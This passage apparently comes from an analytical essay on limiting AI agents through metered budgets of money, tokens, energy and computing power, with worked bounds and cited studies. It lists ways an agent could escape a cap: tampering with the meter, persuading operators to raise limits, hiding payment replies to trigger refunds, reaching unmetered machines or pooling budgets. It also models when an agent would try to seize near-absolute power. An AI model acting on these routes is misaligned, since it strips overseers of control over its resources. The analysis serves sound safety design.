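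Uncounted inflow weakens the result. The gate still keeps the recorded balance at or below $500, but the agent may also hold any money that came in uncounted. If it can get $10 a day this way, the proof guarantees only that it holds at most $800 after thirty days and $4,150 after a year. A fixed cap therefore requires a limit on total uncounted inflow, not just on the daily amount.

An agent might also try to escape its cap by creating other agents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this fails if every agent's own use, plus the budgets it gives to the agents it creates, fits within its own budget. An agent with $500 could keep $100 and give two helpers $250 and $150, and the helpers would have to divide their shares by the same rule. Induction over the tree of agents shows that the whole group uses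 at most $500, however often its members retry failed work. Software can check the division before any model runs, but the proof assumes that the meter keeps each agent's own use within its share.

### Where incentives come back

The proof holds in the world model. In the real world it depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | A way for it to fail |
|---|---|
| Every use of the resource passes through the gate | the agent finds a customer's password or an unmetered machine |
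| The gate knows the most that each action can use | a call to a language model runs longer than expected |
| The record matches what happened | a reply gets lost, and the operators refund a payment that went through |
| The agent cannot change the meter or the cap | the agent edits the record or persuades an operator to raise the limit |

The second failure is common in systems built on language models, because the number of tokens a call uses is known only when the call ends. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a monitor that adds up an agent's resource use after each action and halts the agent once it reaches its budget, whatever the agent is trying to do. They report that in tests on 50 research topics, with three agents working on each, the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000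 by the time the monitor stopped it.

Suppose one call can use at most *m* tokens and the monitor checks only that the agent is still under its budget *B* before each call. The agent can then use almost *B* + *m* tokens, or almost *B* + *km* if it can make *k* calls at once. With a budget of 40,000, calls of up to 20,000 tokens and five calls at a time, it can use nearly 140,000 tokens. The induction works again if the gate sets aside the full *m* before each call and returns what the call doesn't use, but then somebody has to enforce the limit of *m* tokens per call.

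Refunds cause a subtler failure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of two payments, one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes the request failed and refunds it. The second agent spends the refund, and then the first agent's original payment goes through. The group has made three payments on a budget of two, although each step looked correct at the time.

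Their remedy gives every unit of budget exactly one status: available, in transit between agents, reserved, awaiting an outcome, spent or permanently written off. The six amounts always add up to the original grant, which Zhu and Wang prove by induction over the steps of a run. A unit whose outcome is unknown stays charged until the recipient's system provides authenticated evidence of what happened, however long that takes, so the agents may lose the use of money that nobody spent. They checked small versions of the system exhaustively and tested it by crashing two processes at awkward moments, but did not study it in commercial use.

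Zhu and Wang's proof allows for a malicious agent that can repeat messages, disguise one action as another or set off a storm of retries, but cannot forge signatures, alter the trusted records or get around the gate. They explicitly exclude hidden channels and credentials that give the agent direct access to a service.

The agent's goals matter again for some of these exclusions. They make no difference if the agent cannot get around the gate whatever it does. But some assumptions only describe what agents have done so far. An agent may have received no uncounted money only because it has never asked a seller for credit, and an agent with a positive shadow price for money has a reason to ask. Similarly, if operators refund every unanswered payment, an agent has a reason to make replies disappear. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, it gains nothing from a missing reply.

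A designer can test each assumption by asking whether it would still be true if the agent were trying to make it false. An ordinary program doesn't raise this question because, as Foster points out, it terminates without ever weighing whether to.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 per day, the assumptions behind a budget hold for a year with probability about 96%. This calculation is reasonable for a sensor that sometimes breaks, but an agent that searches for a weakness may find it on the first day. So ε has to bound the model's error probability under every policy, including those that search for weaknesses.

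Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner using a learned world model tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They also warn that a model that predicts rewards well may leave out facts that matter for safety. The balance equation for a budget is simple enough to write by hand, which avoids many of the errors a learned model can make. But a person can still forget a source of inflow, and the proof will succeed anyway.

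For the meter, Dalrymple and colleagues propose devices that erase their private keys when anyone tampers with them. If the gate accepts only readings signed with such a key, tampering with the meter leaves the agent with no budget instead of an unlimited one. They add that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, so the proof would have to cover the device's hardware as well as its software.

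### Energy, computing power and money as things to measure

The same balance equation applies to any resource, but the assumptions are easier to secure for some than for others.

| | Energy | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to measure it | the cables that enter the site | the chips, or the software that assigns work to them | bank and sellers' records |
| Likely uncounted inflow | generators on the site | other people's machines | credit, gifts, free trials |
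| What makes a unit go further | better chips and software | better software | lower prices |

Energy is probably the easiest resource to meter. It is conserved, batteries are the only significant way to store it, and the meter can be outside every computer the agent controls. Money can also be metered from outside, because banks and sellers keep records independently of the agent.

Computing power is closer to what a designer usually wants to limit, but harder to define. A count of operations treats a 4-bit calculation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 16-bit one is more precise and uses more energy. The count may also come from software running on the same machines as the agent.

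An energy cap implies a limit on computing power. A kilowatt-hour is 1,000 watts for 3,600 seconds, or 3.6 million joules. Suppose that the most efficient accelerator on the site, meaning a chip built for AI calculations, can perform 10¹² operations per joule, an illustrative round number. Then a kilowatt-hour pays for at most

3.6 × 10⁶ joules × 10¹² operations per joule = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

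A 500-watt server uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would take more than 600 years to supply at that rate. An agent limited to this supply cannot do such a run on site, whatever its goal.

The true number of operations will be lower, because cooling, memory and idle chips also use energy. But the limit is valid only if no chip on the site can do more than 10¹² operations per joule, even using the least energy-intensive kind of operation that would serve the agent. If somebody installs a chip three times as efficient, the limit triples while the energy meter reading stays the same. The world model therefore needs an up-to-date list of hardware or a safe upper estimate of its efficiency.

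The limit also covers only computation inside the metered site. An agent can use very little local energy to send a question to a remote data centre, which can use any amount to answer it. The agent could also download a language model whose training took far more energy than its own budget allows, and the download would barely register on the meter. An energy cap therefore limits an agent's access to computation only if something else controls what crosses the site's network connection.

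### From few resources to little harm

Even if all the assumptions are true and the agent never exceeds its budget, the capacity argument also requires that the harms people fear take more resources than the budget allows. The calculation above supports this premise for a harm that requires a large training run, but the premise is false for many other harms. Deleting a customer's archive can take one command, and publishing a password takes one message. One of Zhu and Wang's example budgets limits an agent that responds to technical incidents to 20 changes to live systems, and any of those changes could delete the archive.

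A designer could try to rule out such cases by bounding the harm per unit of resource. Let *h* be a number such that no action, in any situation, does more than *h* units of harm for each unit of the resource it uses. Adding up the actions then shows that an agent with budget *B* does at most *hB* units of harm. This requires four things:

- The world model has to measure harm, which a budget was supposed to make unnecessary.
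- Harmful actions must all use some of the resource. If an action is free, its harm has to be zero.
- The number *h* has to cover the worst action available, since the agent may choose that action every time.
- The harm of an action has to include whatever follows after the agent stops, since a published password stays public.

Such a bound is easy to find when the harm is the spending itself. Ye and Tan describe an engineering team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Each dollar spent did one dollar of harm, so *h* was 1, and a $500 cap would have limited the loss to $500. The cap would have worked even though the agents weren't seeking power.

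Suppose an agent sends emails for a tenth of a cent each, and the worst possible email could do $10,000 of damage. The harm can then reach $10 million per dollar spent, so a $500 budget gives a correct but useless bound of $5 billion. Cutting the budget to $5 would still leave a bound of $50 million. Restricting the agent to approved recipients or fixed templates might lower the bound much further, because it could make the worst possible email less harmful.

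A designer can also count harmful kinds of action directly. In Zhu and Wang's system, a budget is a list of separate limits, which might cover dollars, disclosures to a particular recipient and "risk units". An agent can't use leftover money to justify an extra disclosure or risk unit unless somebody has authorised an exchange rate, and the system doesn't assume that a small bill means a small risk.

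Disclosures and changes to live systems are easy to count if every one passes through the gate, but risk units are much harder to count. Zhu and Wang's proof requires the gate to ensure that no action uses more than the amount set aside for it, and they say that a budget without this guarantee provides no hard limit. A payment system can block any payment over $50, but nobody can build a similar system that stops an email from doing more than three units of harm, because the harm depends on what readers do with the email. A budget in risk units is therefore only as reliable as the estimates behind it.

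Many harms require a minimum amount of resources rather than a fixed amount per unit of harm, and a budget cap below that minimum rules them out, provided that agents cannot combine their budgets. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If agents in such a group could pool their budgets, they could cause a harm that requires a hundred times any one agent's budget. The theorem about helpers covers a group only when all its members draw on the same original grant, so it doesn't cover agents that different operators started with separate budgets.

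### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap that excludes a harm today may not do so in two years, because the same budget will buy more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly this happens, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The study tracked the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of advanced science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, calculated by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

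At that rate, a fixed dollar cap buys 25 to 100 times as much after two years, so an agent limited to $500 could do what would have cost $12,500 to $50,000 when its operators set the limit. To keep the agent's capacity constant, they would have to lower the cap to $50 to $100 after one year and $5 to $20 after two. Just to keep it from doubling between reviews, they would have to review the cap about every four to five months.

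The rates behind this average differ widely. On the science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest range of scores and 31 for the highest. Over two years, these rates would loosen a cap by factors of about 3 and 960. Models outside the leading group also became cheaper more slowly, by almost a factor of two.

How much of this applies depends on the kind of cap. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If that estimate carries over, a cap on the number of operations loosens about ninefold in two years, and an energy cap loosens further as chips become more efficient. The algorithmic part may be smaller, since Gundlach and colleagues also cite measurements in which energy efficiency, excluding hardware gains, improved only 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. Cheaper hardware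 also matters when an agent buys its own machines. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips had been doubling about every two years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a different result for the price of a completed task, which it calculates from a model's posted price and the number of tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests. It finds that this price index, adjusted for quality, rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025. The uncertainty interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the price may have fallen or risen, but a fivefold annual fall lies outside the interval.

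However, the result is weak evidence against rapid loosening. The token counts all come from July or August 2026, and the calculation applies them to earlier months, so it can't detect a model that came to use fewer tokens over time. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier (the cheapest for their quality) in comparable research. *The Price of Intelligence* concludes that its series cannot test the decline that research found.

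The capacity argument concerns the most an agent could do with its budget. If the agent can choose which model to buy, the relevant price is therefore the lowest available, and using an average price across many models would understate the agent's capacity. If the operators fix the model, the cap loosens only when that model becomes cheaper or the agent learns to use it better.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because these models became larger and reasoned for longer. A budget that paid for 100 benchmark runs on the best model would pay for only 6 to 33 runs on the best model a year later. The capped agent becomes more capable but falls behind the best systems. Which trend matters depends on the harm. If defenders use the newest models, an attack that works today may fail against them next year. But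 the cost of a harm with no such defence, such as searching old files for passwords, keeps falling.

Lowering the cap regularly need not make the agent less useful. If its job stays the same, the job becomes cheaper along with everything else, so a lower cap can leave as much room for the work as last year's did. The operators would need to know what the budget currently buys, and Gundlach and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the cost of running a benchmark along with the score. If the job grows, a lower cap will eventually constrain the agent and give it a reason to look for substitutes.

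### Keeping near-absolute power out of reach

A cap that actually limits an agent's capacity can also make its incentives less worrying. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent could gain near-absolute power. If a cap puts such power out of reach, instrumental convergence predicts the agent's behaviour less well.

Suppose that near-absolute power is worth about 1 to an agent, a failed attempt to get it is worth 0, and carrying on as normal is worth *v*. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth about *p*, so the agent has a reason to try only if *p* is greater than *v*. An agent with easily satisfied goals might have a *v* of 0.9 and need a better than 90% chance of success, while an agent with demanding goals might have a *v* of 0.09 and need only a better than 9% chance. If a cap reduces *p* to zero, neither has a reason to try,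 and the operators don't need to know which kind of agent they have.

This use of the theory avoids the weakest step of the incentive argument. The cap doesn't have to remove every reason to acquire resources, and an agent under it may still want a larger allotment or a faster server. Tarsney leaves open how likely an advanced agent would be to seek power if its chance of success, *p*, were small and failure costly. A designer can reduce *p* without knowing the answer, and at *p* = 0 the question no longer arises.

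A badly chosen cap could have the opposite effect, because it may lower *v* as well as *p*. Suppose an agent with demanding goals has a *v* of 0.16 and a 12% chance of gaining near-absolute power by manipulating people, so it doesn't try. A tight cap on computing power reduces what it can achieve through ordinary work, and *v* falls to 0.09. If the cap doesn't affect the agent's ability to manipulate people, *p* stays at 0.12 and the attempt becomes worthwhile. A cap that leaves enough room for the agent's normal work keeps *v* at 0.16.

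A cap could restrain a very capable agent the way strong competitors otherwise might. But nobody knows how many resources an attempt at near-absolute power would take, and an agent that succeeds through persuasion might need few. Even if the dollar cost were known, the margin between the budget and that cost would shrink as prices fell. At the faster of Gundlach and colleagues' rates, a budget equal to one fiftieth of the cost of an attempt today would be twice the cost in two years.
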